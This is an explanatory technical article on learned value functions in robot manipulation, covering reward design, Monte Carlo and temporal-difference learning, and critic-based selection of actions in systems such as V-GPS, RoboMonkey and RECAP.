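# Learned value functions in robot manipulation, their generalisation and their safety

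## What a learned value function is

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions by trial and feedback, a value function gives the total reward a decision-maker can expect from a given situation onwards. In robot manipulation, the decision-maker is usually an arm with a gripper, the situation is what its cameras and joint sensors detect, and the reward marks success at a task such as folding a shirt or packing a box. A *learned* value function is a neural network that researchers fit to recordings of earlier attempts. Engineers use its estimates to choose between candidate movements, train the robot's controller and compare predicted futures.

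The value function has to be learned because an exact table would need one entry for every possible situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the number of entries as M^n for a situation described by n variables with M levels each. Seven joints with 100 positions each already require 10^14 entries, even without including any objects on the counter. A network interpolates instead of storing every value, so its output is an estimate that can be wrong.

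### The robot, its policy and its data

Suppose a robot arm at a kitchen counter is told to put a mug on a shelf. Its *policy* is the rule that turns its observations and the instruction into an action. Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). To build one, researchers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. The VLA in *TwinRL* (2026), for example, takes a sentence and images from a side camera and a wrist camera, and outputs seven numbers that control the gripper.

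Large networks compute actions more slowly than robot arms need them. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, the arms receive 50 commands a second, but one call of the VLA takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, during which the arms need at least five commands. This is one reason why policies output *action chunks*, short sequences of actions from a single call. The robot carries out the whole chunk, or only its beginning, before the next call.

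A *rollout* is the recording of one attempt by a policy, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A *world model* is a network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. Given the current camera image and a chunk of actions that lifts a mug, it might output an image of the mug ten centimetres higher. A later section covers planning with these predictions.

### Reward and return

A reward $r_t$ is a number attached to step t. The simplest choice for the mug is 1 at the step when it comes to stand on the shelf, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the attempt. Later rewards usually shrink by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

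$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the mug's reward, an attempt that succeeds k steps from now has a return of $\gamma^k$, and a failed attempt has a return of 0. At γ = 1 the return depends only on whether the attempt succeeds, however long it takes, while at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Gammelli and colleagues note that a γ below 1 also keeps the return finite for a task that never ends. The mug task does end, so discounting there mainly favours faster success.

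### State value, action value and advantage

The *state value* is the expected return from situation s when policy π carries on from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The superscript marks the policy, and the value of a state depends on which policy acts from there. Suppose the gripper holds the mug by the rim. A practised person steering the arm by remote control might succeed from there nineteen times in twenty, and a clumsy policy half the time, so the same state has a higher value under the person's control. The value network that Amin and colleagues train at first estimates the returns of human demonstrations, then moves towards a mixture of human and robot performance as the robot's own rollouts join the data.

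The *action value* is the expected return after taking action a in situation s and following π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

Here a may be a whole action chunk. Averaging Q over the actions that the policy would take gives back V, and the difference between them is the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the policy does on average in that situation. The network that outputs any of these estimates is called a *critic*.

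Q is the more convenient quantity for choosing an action, because one can score each candidate and take the highest. V alone cannot rank candidates, since it has no input for the action. One also needs to know which situation each action leads to, and this is where a world model comes in. For recorded data the difficulty disappears, because the recording contains the next situation. Amin and colleagues therefore compute advantages from V only. They add up the rewards over N recorded steps, add the value of the situation reached, and subtract the value of the situation at the start:

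$$A \approx r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose each step until success gives a reward of −1, so V is minus the number of steps still to go. If V was −30 when the gripper touched the mug and is −12 ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 12 + 30 = 8, because the robot made progress in ten steps that usually takes 18. In one successful laundry-folding episode plotted in the paper, the advantage turns negative when the left arm swings up and crumples a shirt the robot had already folded.

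### One choice under two discounts

The robot can now choose between two ways of picking up the mug. Action A is a careful grasp around the body, which leads to success in 10 steps with probability 0.9. Action B is a quick pinch at the rim, which leads to success in 5 steps with probability 0.6. The reward is 1 on success, so each action value is the probability of success times $\gamma^k$.

| Action | Chance of success | Steps | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.8 |
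|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful grasp | 0.9 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| B, quick pinch | 0.6 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

At a discount of 0.95 the careful grasp has the higher value, while at 0.8 the quick pinch has twice its value. The two values are equal when $\gamma^5$ = 0.6/0.9, at a discount of about 0.92. If the policy picks each action half the time, V is 0.50 at the higher discount and 0.15 at the lower one, and the advantage of the careful grasp goes from +0.04 to −0.05, even though the mug is equally likely to fall in both cases.

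The preferred grasp can also switch under other rewards. If each step gives a reward of −1 and failure adds a further penalty C, with no discount and with failed attempts lasting as long as successful ones, the careful grasp has a value of −10 − 0.1C and the pinch −5 − 0.4C. The careful grasp then has the higher value only if C exceeds about 17. Choosing C therefore means deciding how many extra seconds are acceptable to avoid breaking a mug. The control rate also affects values, because discounts apply per step. At 50 steps a second, a discount of 0.95 shrinks a reward one second away to 8% of its size. Since values depend on the chosen reward and discount, values from two systems that differ in either are not on a common scale.

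### Two ways to learn a value from data

*Monte Carlo* learning uses ordinary regression to train the network to predict the return that followed each recorded situation in the same attempt. Amin and colleagues refine this slightly. They sort the returns into 201 bins, train the network to output a probability for each bin, and take the mean as V. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), which turns a video-generation model into a combined policy, world model and value function, also labels every recorded step with the observed return.

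Monte Carlo targets are noisy. If a robot grasps and carries a mug well but drops it at the last moment because the handle is wet, Monte Carlo learning gives every earlier situation in that rollout a target of 0, including the good grasp. The estimate for that grasp rises again only after many other rollouts with similar grasps.

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning does not wait for the outcome. It corrects each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation, a move known as bootstrapping:

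$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

The step size α sets the size of each correction. Suppose the estimate for "mug just grasped" is 0.50, the estimate for the next recorded situation, "mug in front of the shelf", is 0.80, γ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. The target is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the estimate for the grasp rises to 0.526. In the wet-handle rollout, Monte Carlo learning with the same step size would have lowered it to 0.45. The TD target is less noisy than the Monte Carlo target because the 0.80 already summarises many other attempts that passed in front of the shelf. Real outcomes enter only at the last step of each attempt, and repeated updates carry their effect back to earlier steps.

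The procedure relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation equals the expected reward of the next step plus the expected discounted value of the situation that follows. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the version for success probabilities in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*: a correct estimate equals the expected estimate one step later. Step-by-step regression that starts from the final outcomes therefore arrives at the same target as regression on the outcomes themselves. The proof assumes ideal regression over the whole distribution of rollouts. With finite data and an imperfect network, the two methods give different estimates.

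TD targets are less noisy than Monte Carlo targets, but they can accumulate error because they rely on the network's own outputs, and each update passes errors back. Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off for robot data in *SeeQ* and cite earlier experiments in which the error of Q grew almost exponentially with the length of the task. One of their own tasks, hanging a shirt, takes one to two minutes at 60 steps a second, which is at least 3,600 steps. A discount of 0.999 per step would leave 3% of the final reward at the start of such a task, and 0.99 would leave practically nothing. To shorten the prediction horizon, their network first names the current subtask in words, such as inserting the hanger into a sleeve, and then predicts the value for that subtask alone.

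The methods also differ in whose behaviour the value describes. A Monte Carlo value belongs to whoever produced the data, people and old policies alike. TD can stay with the same behaviour by using the next recorded action in its target, a variant called SARSA. It can also put a better action there. Singh and colleagues sample eight chunks from a policy at the next situation and build the target from the one with the highest estimate, so that the result describes an improved policy which nobody has yet run. (Taking the highest of several estimates also favours estimates that are too high, a problem with a section of its own below.)

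They conclude that, without TD, a value function cannot improve a policy far beyond the one that collected the data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function trained by TD could be better, but use Monte Carlo because they found it simple and highly reliable. The two positions are compatible because Amin's team repeatedly collects new rollouts with the improved policy and refits the value function to them, so its estimates keep up with the policy. This requires robot time. For cardboard-box assembly, each round took 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. A laboratory with a fixed dataset and no robot time available has a stronger reason to accept the risks of TD.

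### Where the rewards come from

Robot recordings contain images, joint positions and motor commands, but rarely rewards, so someone has to add rewards before any of these methods can be used.

The easiest source of rewards is a successful demonstration. If a person steers the arm until a mug is on the shelf, the last step gets a reward of 1 and the earlier steps get 0. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) applies this rule with a discount of 0.99 and gives every step of a failed attempt a target of 0. In a successful attempt of 200 steps, the first step then has a target of about 0.14 and the middle one about 0.37. Some datasets give a reward of 1 to each of the last few steps, which raises the scale of the values.

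A value function trained only on successful attempts learns little about failure. If every attempt ends with the mug on the shelf, only the time left varies. *Cosmos Policy* reports that demonstrations were not enough for planning for this reason, and its developers then recorded rollouts labelled as a success, a failure or with a fractional score. Failures can also be made from successful videos. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes playing the videos backwards, cutting them short, or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Each method gives the value function a different distinction to learn. For example, a reversed video of the mug placement shows the arm carefully lifting the mug off the shelf, which looks nothing like a mug slipping.

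Human judgements of success are closer to what people want, and they depend on the criterion. Amin and colleagues had annotators check points such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and combined the answers into one label of success or failure. In one experiment, they counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. The time limit is also part of the criterion. *V-VLAPS* (2026) gives an attempt that runs out of time the same 0 as any other failure. Most failures in Amin and colleagues' box assembly task were timeouts, so a low value there often means that the robot is too slow.

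Time to completion gives a denser signal. In Amin's scheme, each step carries a penalty of 1, success ends the attempt with no further penalty, and failure adds a large one. The value of a promising situation is then minus the number of steps left. Because folding laundry takes longer than many other tasks, the team divides the values for each task by the length of its longest attempt, which puts them all between −1 and 0. A value of −0.2 therefore represents different numbers of seconds in different tasks.

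These labels record only what someone thought to mark. An attempt that puts the mug on the shelf but pushes a glass off it still gets the full 1. Engineers can instead build a *safety value*, which is based on a specified failure and is covered in a later section.

### What a value is not

Several other learned scores look like a value when plotted, and papers use the names inconsistently. Liang and colleagues classify expected returns as one of five families of "reward models". In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) use "value model" for any learned evaluator of how well an execution meets its goal. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) calls an estimate of current progress between 0 and 1 a "value function". Wu and colleagues call their output a reward, but it is the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, which is a state value with a reward of 1 for success and no discount.

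The differences come out when an attempt goes wrong. The table below uses invented numbers for two moments in the mug task.

| Score | What it estimates | Mug just above the shelf, grip slipping | Mug dropped, upright on the counter, within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success classifier | Is the task done now? | 0 | 0 |
| Progress estimate | How far along is it? | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| State value, γ = 1 | Will this policy finish? | 0.4 | 0.8 |

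*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes a *success classifier* as a yes-or-no decision about whether the robot has reached the goal. It is useful for labelling rollouts and for stopping the robot, but it cannot distinguish the two moments in the table. A *progress estimate* places the present state on a scale from start to finish. Developers often train it on elapsed time in successful demonstrations, where progress and the chance of success rise together. The value in the right-hand column stays high because this policy is good at picking up a mug from the counter. It is therefore correct for the progress score to fall when the robot drops the mug and for the value to barely change. Liang and colleagues also observe that the expected return can stay high after the robot loses an achievement if recovery is likely.

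From here on, *reward model* has the narrow sense of a model that scores what has happened, either the current step or a finished attempt. A value predicts what is still to come. If a training system confuses the two and gives the predicted probability of success as the reward at every step, a robot that hovers in front of the shelf with a 0.9 probability of success collects 90 points in 100 steps, while one that sets the mug down at once collects almost nothing. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues subtract 1 from the probability before using it as a reward, so each step of hovering receives a small penalty.

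A score with fixed upper and lower limits is not necessarily a probability. *Motus2* (2026) uses values from −1 to 1, trained to rank rollouts against one another. Four executions in the paper end with values between 0.63 and 0.65, which can't mean a 64% chance of success because all four had already succeeded. Such a scale is good enough for picking the better of two rollouts, but a rule such as "stop below a 50% chance" needs calibrated probabilities.

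The last number that people mistake for a value is the probability that the policy assigns to an action. A VLA trained to imitate assigns a higher probability to actions that resemble its demonstrations. If nine in ten demonstrators took the mug by the handle, the handle grasp gets a probability of about 0.9, and it may keep most of that even when the handle faces a wall and the grasp is bound to fail. The best available action may be one that the policy proposes once in ten samples. Liang and colleagues leave action likelihoods out of their survey because a likelihood describes how probable an action is, not whether it gets the task done.

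## Ranking candidate actions by predicted value

The most direct use of an action value is to choose the robot's next action. A program collects several candidate actions, the critic estimates Q for each in the current situation, and the robot executes the candidate with the highest estimate. The procedure then repeats with new camera images. When the N candidates are samples from a policy, this is called *best-of-N selection*. In a softer version, the program picks a candidate at random, with higher probability for higher estimates. Neither version changes the policy's weights, so an engineer can add a critic to a trained policy and later remove it.

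### Searching over all movements

QT-Opt, a grasping system from Google, chooses each movement by searching for the one with the highest Q-value, and has no separate policy. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained its Q-network, which has about 1.2 million parameters, on more than 580,000 real grasp attempts.

A gripper can move in infinitely many ways, so the program cannot score every action. It searches with the *cross-entropy method*, which works in rounds. The program draws a batch of random movements, say 64, from a broad bell curve and scores each one. It keeps the best few, fits a narrower bell curve to those, and draws the next batch from the new curve. If the best movements in the first batch all go two to four centimetres to the left, most of the second batch will lie in that range. After the last round, the robot executes the best movement found. In QT-Opt, all these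 scores lie between 0 and 1 because the last layer of the network squeezes its output into that range (*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, 2019).

The arm repeats the search while it moves, so it can correct its approach if the object shifts. On objects absent from the training data, 96% of grasps succeeded. This result covers only one skill. It took hundreds of thousands of attempts because a critic that ranks arbitrary movements must be accurate over the whole action space. In most later systems, a policy trained by imitation proposes the candidates, so the critic only has to rank plausible movements.

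### Scoring whole skills

A candidate can also be a complete skill instead of a single movement. In SayCan, the system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), each skill has its own policy, value function and short description, such as "pick up the can". A language model scores how useful the described skill would be as the next step towards the person's request, and the value function scores how likely the robot is to complete it from its current state. The system runs the skill with the highest product of the two scores.

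If someone asks for a mug while the robot is in the next room, the language model might give "pick up the mug" a usefulness of 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.3. No mug is within reach, so the values are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot drives to the counter first. It would have tried to grasp a mug that was not there if it had used only the language model's scores, and would have chosen whatever skill was easiest if it had used only the values.

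SayCan sometimes ranks skills using values learned for a different policy from the one that moves the arm. Its developers found that policies trained by imitation succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, but imitation produces no value function. They therefore used value functions trained by temporal differences for every skill, including those whose policies were trained by imitation. This works as long as the same skills are feasible for both policies. A value function for a weak grasping policy would underrate the grasps that the better policy could manage.

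### Re-ranking the samples of a frozen policy

By 2024 several groups had released *generalist policies*, which follow written instructions and control more than one type of robot. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) examined the failures of one of them, the open-source Octo. It gripped a slippery plastic pepper at a bad point, let go of a mushroom before it was over the cloth, and held on to a piece of sushi until the arm had drifted past the pot. Octo usually found the right object and moved in the right direction, but failed on details such as where to grip and when to let go. The paper's method, Value-Guided Policy Steering (V-GPS), leaves the policy unchanged and uses a critic to choose among the actions it samples.

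They trained the critic on two public datasets: Bridge V2, with 45,000 demonstrations on a small WidowX arm, and Fractal, with 130,000 episodes on Google's mobile robot. Neither came with rewards, so the team labelled the last three steps of each demonstration as success and all earlier steps as not yet successful. In the final version, success steps have a reward of 0 and earlier steps a reward of −1, with a discount of 0.98. Because this scheme treats every recording as a success, the training data contain no labelled failures. To compensate, the training objective lowers the value estimates for actions unlike the recorded ones, as a later section explains. The critic uses a ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, to process the camera image together with the instruction. Two further layers then incorporate the seven numbers that describe the action. The critic has 25.6 million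 parameters, less than half a percent as many as OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion.

At each step the program draws K actions from the policy, scores them, and picks one with a probability given by the softmax function:

$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{Q(s,a_j)/\beta}}$$

The temperature β sets how strongly the critic's values affect which action is chosen. Suppose three candidates have Q = −12, −10 and −9, which under V-GPS's rewards and discount correspond to success after roughly 14, 11 and 10 more steps. At β = 1, the exponentials of their Q-values relative to the best candidate's are $e^{-3}$ = 0.05, $e^{-1}$ = 0.37 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.42, gives the probabilities.

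| Q | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 3.5% | practically 0 |
| −10 | 26% | 0.005% |
| −9 | 70.5% | 99.995% |

At a temperature of β = 0.1, the program almost always takes the best candidate, and as β approaches 0 the rule becomes best-of-N selection. At a very high temperature, all candidates are equally likely, and the robot behaves as if it had no critic. The right temperature depends on the scale of the values. For estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale like QT-Opt's, β = 1 gives the best candidate only a 46% chance of being chosen. An engineer who replaces the critic therefore has to set the temperature again.

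### What V-GPS achieved

The team ran 20 trials for each of six tasks on a real WidowX arm, with and without the critic. The policy was Octo-small-1.5. With the critic, the robot chose among 50 candidate actions (K = 50) and always took the one with the highest estimated value.

| Task | Successes in 20, policy alone | Successes in 20, with V-GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper in pot | 3 | 7 |
| Sweet potato on cloth | 6 | 7 |
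| Mushroom on cloth | 7 | 14 |
| Mushroom in pot | 6 | 11 |
| Sushi in pot | 2 | 6 |
| Spoon in pot | 5 | 8 |
| All six | 29 of 120 (0.24) | 53 of 120 (0.44) |

The paper's headline figure of +82% is the relative size of this increase. Average success rose by 20 percentage points, and more than half of the attempts still failed. The rise from 29 to 53 successes is too large to be luck, but the numbers for individual tasks are too small to show much. The sweet potato task, for example, gained only one success. The mushroom task gained the most, because the critic assigned higher values to actions that kept the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth. Gains on a lowered table and on a tabletop absent from the data were at least as large as those on a familiar one.

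The results in simulation are more mixed. The team tested five policies on six tasks in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the real WidowX and Google Robot set-ups. They ran 300 trials per task for most policies and 50 for OpenVLA.

| Policy | Average alone | Average with V-GPS | Tasks on which success fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 0.27 | 0.34 | spoon on towel, 0.52 to 0.46 |
| Octo-base | 0.17 | 0.18 | spoon on towel, 0.25 to 0.21; picking up a can, 0.29 to 0.24 |
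| Octo-small-1.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | none |
| RT-1-X | 0.12 | 0.14 | moving one object near another, 0.44 to 0.42 |
| OpenVLA | 0.24 | 0.27 | carrot on plate, 0.06 to 0.04 |

For Octo-base, the average over the two Google Robot tasks fell from 0.17 to 0.14. The gain of 0.03 for OpenVLA is about one standard error of the difference at 50 trials per task, so it could easily be chance. For Octo-small, more than four fifths of the total gain comes from one task, putting an eggplant into a basket behind a low wall, where success rose from 0.49 to 0.84. The simulated figures also somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Nakamoto and colleagues tried two values of K and three temperatures and reported the best result for each policy, and the best of six noisy results tends to be high partly by chance. The real-robot figures are less affected by this problem and are better evidence.

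Further experiments on the eggplant task tested the policy and critic separately. Choosing at random among Octo-small's samples left the success rate at 0.49, so sampling alone doesn't help. Using the critic to choose among random movements never succeeded. QT-Opt's critic could control an arm without a policy, but it was trained on real attempts at a single skill and used with a search that ran for several rounds. When the critic ranked Octo-small's samples, the success rate rose from 0.77 with 10 candidates to 0.84 with 50, then fell to 0.63 with 100. With a critic trained by a different offline method, the rate fell from 0.59 with 10 candidates to 0.35 with 100, which is lower than the policy achieved on its own. A later section explains why adding candidates can lead to worse choices.

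Nakamoto and colleagues name three limits of their method. The policy has to produce varied samples, because a policy that always outputs the same action gives the critic nothing to choose between. The extra computation could rule the method out for tasks that need fast control. They expect the method to give only limited help with unseen objects and instructions, because the critic's data come from two types of robot.

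### A second test, and a much larger verifier

A year later, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) tested V-GPS under just these conditions in *RoboMonkey*. They combined it with OpenVLA on four real tasks with unfamiliar instructions, objects or distractors, such as lifting a hammer into a basket. In 40 attempts each, OpenVLA alone succeeded in 35%, OpenVLA with V-GPS in 30%, and OpenVLA with the group's own scoring model in 60%. The first two results differ by only two attempts, so V-GPS may have done no harm, but it showed no sign of the improvement seen with Octo. V-GPS also lowered OpenVLA's success in their simulated tests. These results deserve some caution because Kwok's team was comparing its own method with a rival, but they fit the limits that the V-GPS team had described.

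Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. On the same four simulated WidowX tasks, OpenVLA alone averages 5% success in the V-GPS paper and roughly 38% in *RoboMonkey*. That gap is larger than most of the gains either paper reports, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.

*RoboMonkey* scores candidate actions with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. To train it, the team sampled actions for recorded situations and compared them in pairs, counting the action closer to the human demonstrator's as better. This gave 20 million comparisons without human labelling. The score estimates only how close an action is to what a demonstrator would have done, so it is not a value. If the demonstrator reached for a mug from the right, a clumsy grasp from the right can outrank a good one from the left. A *verifier* is any network that scores a candidate action before the robot executes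 it, so the term covers both value functions and models like this one.

At run time the program samples a few actions from the VLA, fits a Gaussian to their movements and draws 16 candidates from it, which takes little compute. A majority vote among the original samples decides whether the gripper opens or closes, and the verifier can't change the result. If most samples release the mushroom too early, every candidate the verifier scores will too. V-GPS made some of its largest gains by correcting this kind of mistake.

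The larger verifier also helped on familiar tasks. In SIMPLER, it raised OpenVLA's average by 9 points to 47.5%. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, it raised the average from 49.8% to 56.5% after the team adapted both OpenVLA and the verifier to the tasks, though performance did not change on two of the ten. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) also sample several action chunks and use a visual verifier to pick one.

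### Changing an action instead of choosing one

Best-of-N selection can only return one of the candidates. If Q for a grasp is highest at three centimetres above the counter and the policy has sampled grasps at five, six and eight centimetres, selection returns the grasp at five. Because the critic is a differentiable network, a program can also compute the gradient of Q with respect to the action, which is the direction in which a small change to the action raises Q fastest, and move the action that way.

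Many policies make this convenient because they generate actions by *denoising*. They start from random numbers and remove noise in a series of steps, often about ten, until a usable action chunk remains. Diffusion and flow matching are two ways to train such a policy. Ye (2025), in *Steering Diffusion Policies with Value-Guided Denoising*, keeps a diffusion policy frozen and uses the critic's gradient to guide its denoising steps. In simplified form, each step becomes

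$$a \leftarrow \text{denoise}(a) + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

where η sets the size of the push. The denoising keeps the action close to what the policy has learned, and the gradient moves it towards higher estimates. On Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this workshop paper reports substantially higher success rates than earlier combinations of diffusion policies and reinforcement learning. It is an early result, and the evidence is thinner than the real-robot trials of V-GPS.

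A half-denoised action is a poor input for a critic trained on finished ones. At each step, *QPILOTS* (2026) therefore estimates the finished action that the current noisy one would lead to, computes the critic's gradient at that estimate, and uses it to correct the noisy action. The method averaged 90% success over 50 tasks on a benchmark that starts with recorded data and continues with new attempts. With a large frozen VLA, it matched or beat earlier run-time methods on six simulated tasks.

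Gradient guidance requires access to the policy's internal steps, whereas V-GPS needs only finished samples, so it also works with a policy that a company offers as an online service. The gradient can also move an action further from the demonstrations than any sample would be, into regions where the critic has little data. If the critic's peak at three centimetres is an error, selection still returns the five-centimetre grasp, while the gradient moves the action towards the error.

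### When the policy never proposes a good action

If a fraction p of the policy's samples would lead to success, the chance that K independent samples include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each sampled action has probability p = 0.1 of being good, ten samples contain a good action 65% of the time, and fifty nearly always do. If p = 0.001, fifty samples contain one only 5% of the time, and if p = 0, taking more samples doesn't help. Random movements ranked by the V-GPS critic had a success rate of zero, which is an extreme case of having too few good actions to choose from.

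A policy that nearly always fails may still propose good actions. Octo-small-1.5 succeeded at the simulated eggplant task in 1% of attempts alone and in 44% with V-GPS. A task takes many steps, and a policy that chooses badly at a few of them will usually fail, even if good alternatives were available each time. Kwok and colleagues sampled 10,000 actions for each of 1,000 recorded situations and assumed a perfect verifier, which always picks the action closest to the demonstrator's. This reduced OpenVLA's error by 59%. With the same verifier, the best of about a hundred uniformly random actions also beat the action that OpenVLA ranked first.

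Scoring is often the weak point, but there are two reasons not to expect too much from extra samples. The error falls roughly as a power law in the number of samples, and if that law holds from the first sample on, each tenfold increase removes only about a fifth of the remaining error. The perfect verifier also has the demonstrator's answer, which no critic has on a new task. In the V-GPS experiments, five policies started with success rates between 0 and 7% at stacking blocks, and none gained more than two percentage points. The published numbers don't show whether the samples contained no precise placements or the critic failed to score them above the others.

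Under this selection rule, the robot acts even when every candidate is bad, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between estimates. Candidates with Q = −42, −40 and −39 get the same probabilities as those with −12, −10 and −9, although the first set is much closer to −50, the value of an action that never leads to success under V-GPS's rewards. An engineer could stop the arm when the highest estimate falls below a threshold, but this requires calibrated values.

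Other methods change the candidate actions themselves. *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026) starts from a coarse reference action, such as a movement in a certain direction. The method runs the policy's denoising backwards from this action to find the corresponding starting noise, then forwards to produce an action that follows the coarse direction but resembles those the policy has learned. An older alternative trains a small network by reinforcement learning to choose the starting noise. Both can produce actions that ordinary sampling would almost never find. However, flow reversal needs a sensible direction from outside the policy, and the older method requires further training of the robot.

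### When scoring takes longer than the control loop allows

V-GPS adds little time to each decision. Octo-small alone needs 75 milliseconds. With the critic, it needs 96 milliseconds for ten candidates, 120 for fifty and 160 for a hundred. The WidowX set-up needs a new action every 200 milliseconds, so there is time for even a hundred candidates. This speed depends on a small critic and on a policy that can draw many samples in parallel. The team's OpenVLA software could not sample in parallel, so it had to run the 7-billion-parameter model once for every candidate.

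*RoboMonkey* needs about 650 milliseconds to sample and score 16 candidates on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, which allows about one and a half decisions a second. An arm that takes 50 commands a second, like those of Amin and colleagues, would need more than 30 commands in that time. A mug that slides off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor after 430 milliseconds, which is less time than one decision takes. Kwok and colleagues say that their system may not suit tasks that need high-frequency control.

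One solution is to separate the slow choice of actions from the fast control of the arm. In *Hume* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a large VLA with an added Q-network produces five candidate chunks of 30 actions each, four times a second, and passes on the one with the highest Q. A much smaller policy splits this chunk into pieces of 15 actions, adjusts each piece to the latest camera image, and sends the arm 90 actions a second. At that rate 30 actions last a third of a second, so the next chunk arrives before the robot finishes the current one.

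In *Hume*, the VLA removes a different amount of noise from each candidate action, which makes the candidates more varied, and the small policy removes the remaining noise. These differences also make the critic's contribution harder to measure. Choosing at random among the five candidates cuts average success on the LIBERO benchmark from 98.6% to 84.9%, but some of those candidates still contain noise, so a random choice does worse than producing only one candidate, which reached 93.8%. Compared with that fairer baseline, the critic and the extra samples together add about five percentage points.

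For the simulated WidowX tasks, Song and colleagues report an average of 72.6%, which includes attempts where the robot only grasped the object. The average for completed tasks alone is 61%, compared with 53% with a single candidate and 27% for π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. On real robots, removing the extra candidates lowered the score by 37 points, far more than in simulation. The team describes the robot missing a grasp, choosing a different candidate and succeeding on the second try, where other policies remained stuck.

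*FM-Steer*, presented at CVPR in 2026, uses the same division of labour. A critic selects among partly denoised chunks, and a small separate network finishes the selected one at high speed. The chunks are shorter for some robots, with four actions from the VLA and two from the fast network on the simulated Google Robot. There the system succeeded in 78.7% of attempts in scenes that match the real ones and in 74.1% with changed lighting, textures and camera positions, compared with 58.8% and 54.8% for π0. These figures are identical to those of *Hume*, and the two designs are nearly the same, so they should count as one result, not as confirmation by a second group. In *FM-Steer*'s detailed results, RT-1, an older policy without a critic, opened and closed drawers in 73% of attempts in the matching scenes, compared with 59% for *FM-Steer*. Under changed conditions, RT-1's success fell to 32%,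 while *FM-Steer* kept 45%.

Under this division, the small policy reacts to new images within a fraction of a second, but no critic evaluates its adjustments. If the mug starts to slip just after a selection, the current chunk was still chosen using an image from before the slip.

A robot can also benefit from a critic without running it during control. The fast variant of *VaLoP* (2026) trains a small additional network to predict the correction that a critic's gradient would have made to each noisy action. For π0.5, a successor of π0, this network has 0.9 million parameters. Training requires 100 to 300 recorded attempts per task and takes between 1.6 and 2.9 hours on one graphics processor. Because the network has to learn each task separately, the method is less convenient than a critic that works with any policy. Zhang and Shah go further and fine-tune the policy itself on rollouts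 that passed their verifier.

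## Training a robot policy on value estimates

Engineers can also use a critic only during training. The critic scores actions that people and robots have already recorded, training makes the policy favour the ones with high scores, and the policy then controls the arm without the critic. This avoids the delay of ranking candidate actions at run time. However, errors in the value estimates end up in the policy's weights, so switching off the critic does not remove them.

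The most detailed example is RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), the method that Amin and colleagues used to train π\*0.6. They first described it in November 2025 and presented a revised version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. π\*0.6 is a version of the VLA π0.6 with one extra input, a short text that labels an action as better or worse than a threshold.

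### From outcomes to labels

In RECAP, the team first pre-trains a critic and a policy on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, which cover many tasks and several types of robot. It then specialises the policy for one task, such as making espresso, first by ordinary imitation of demonstrations and then in rounds of practice. In each round, the robots attempt the task, annotators mark every attempt as a success or a failure, and the team refits first the critic and then the policy to all the data for that task. The team restarts both networks from their pre-trained weights each time, which it found useful for avoiding drift over several rounds.

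The reward is the time penalty from the first section, written out in full:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

C_fail is the large penalty for failure. No term covers damage or danger along the way, which a later section takes up.

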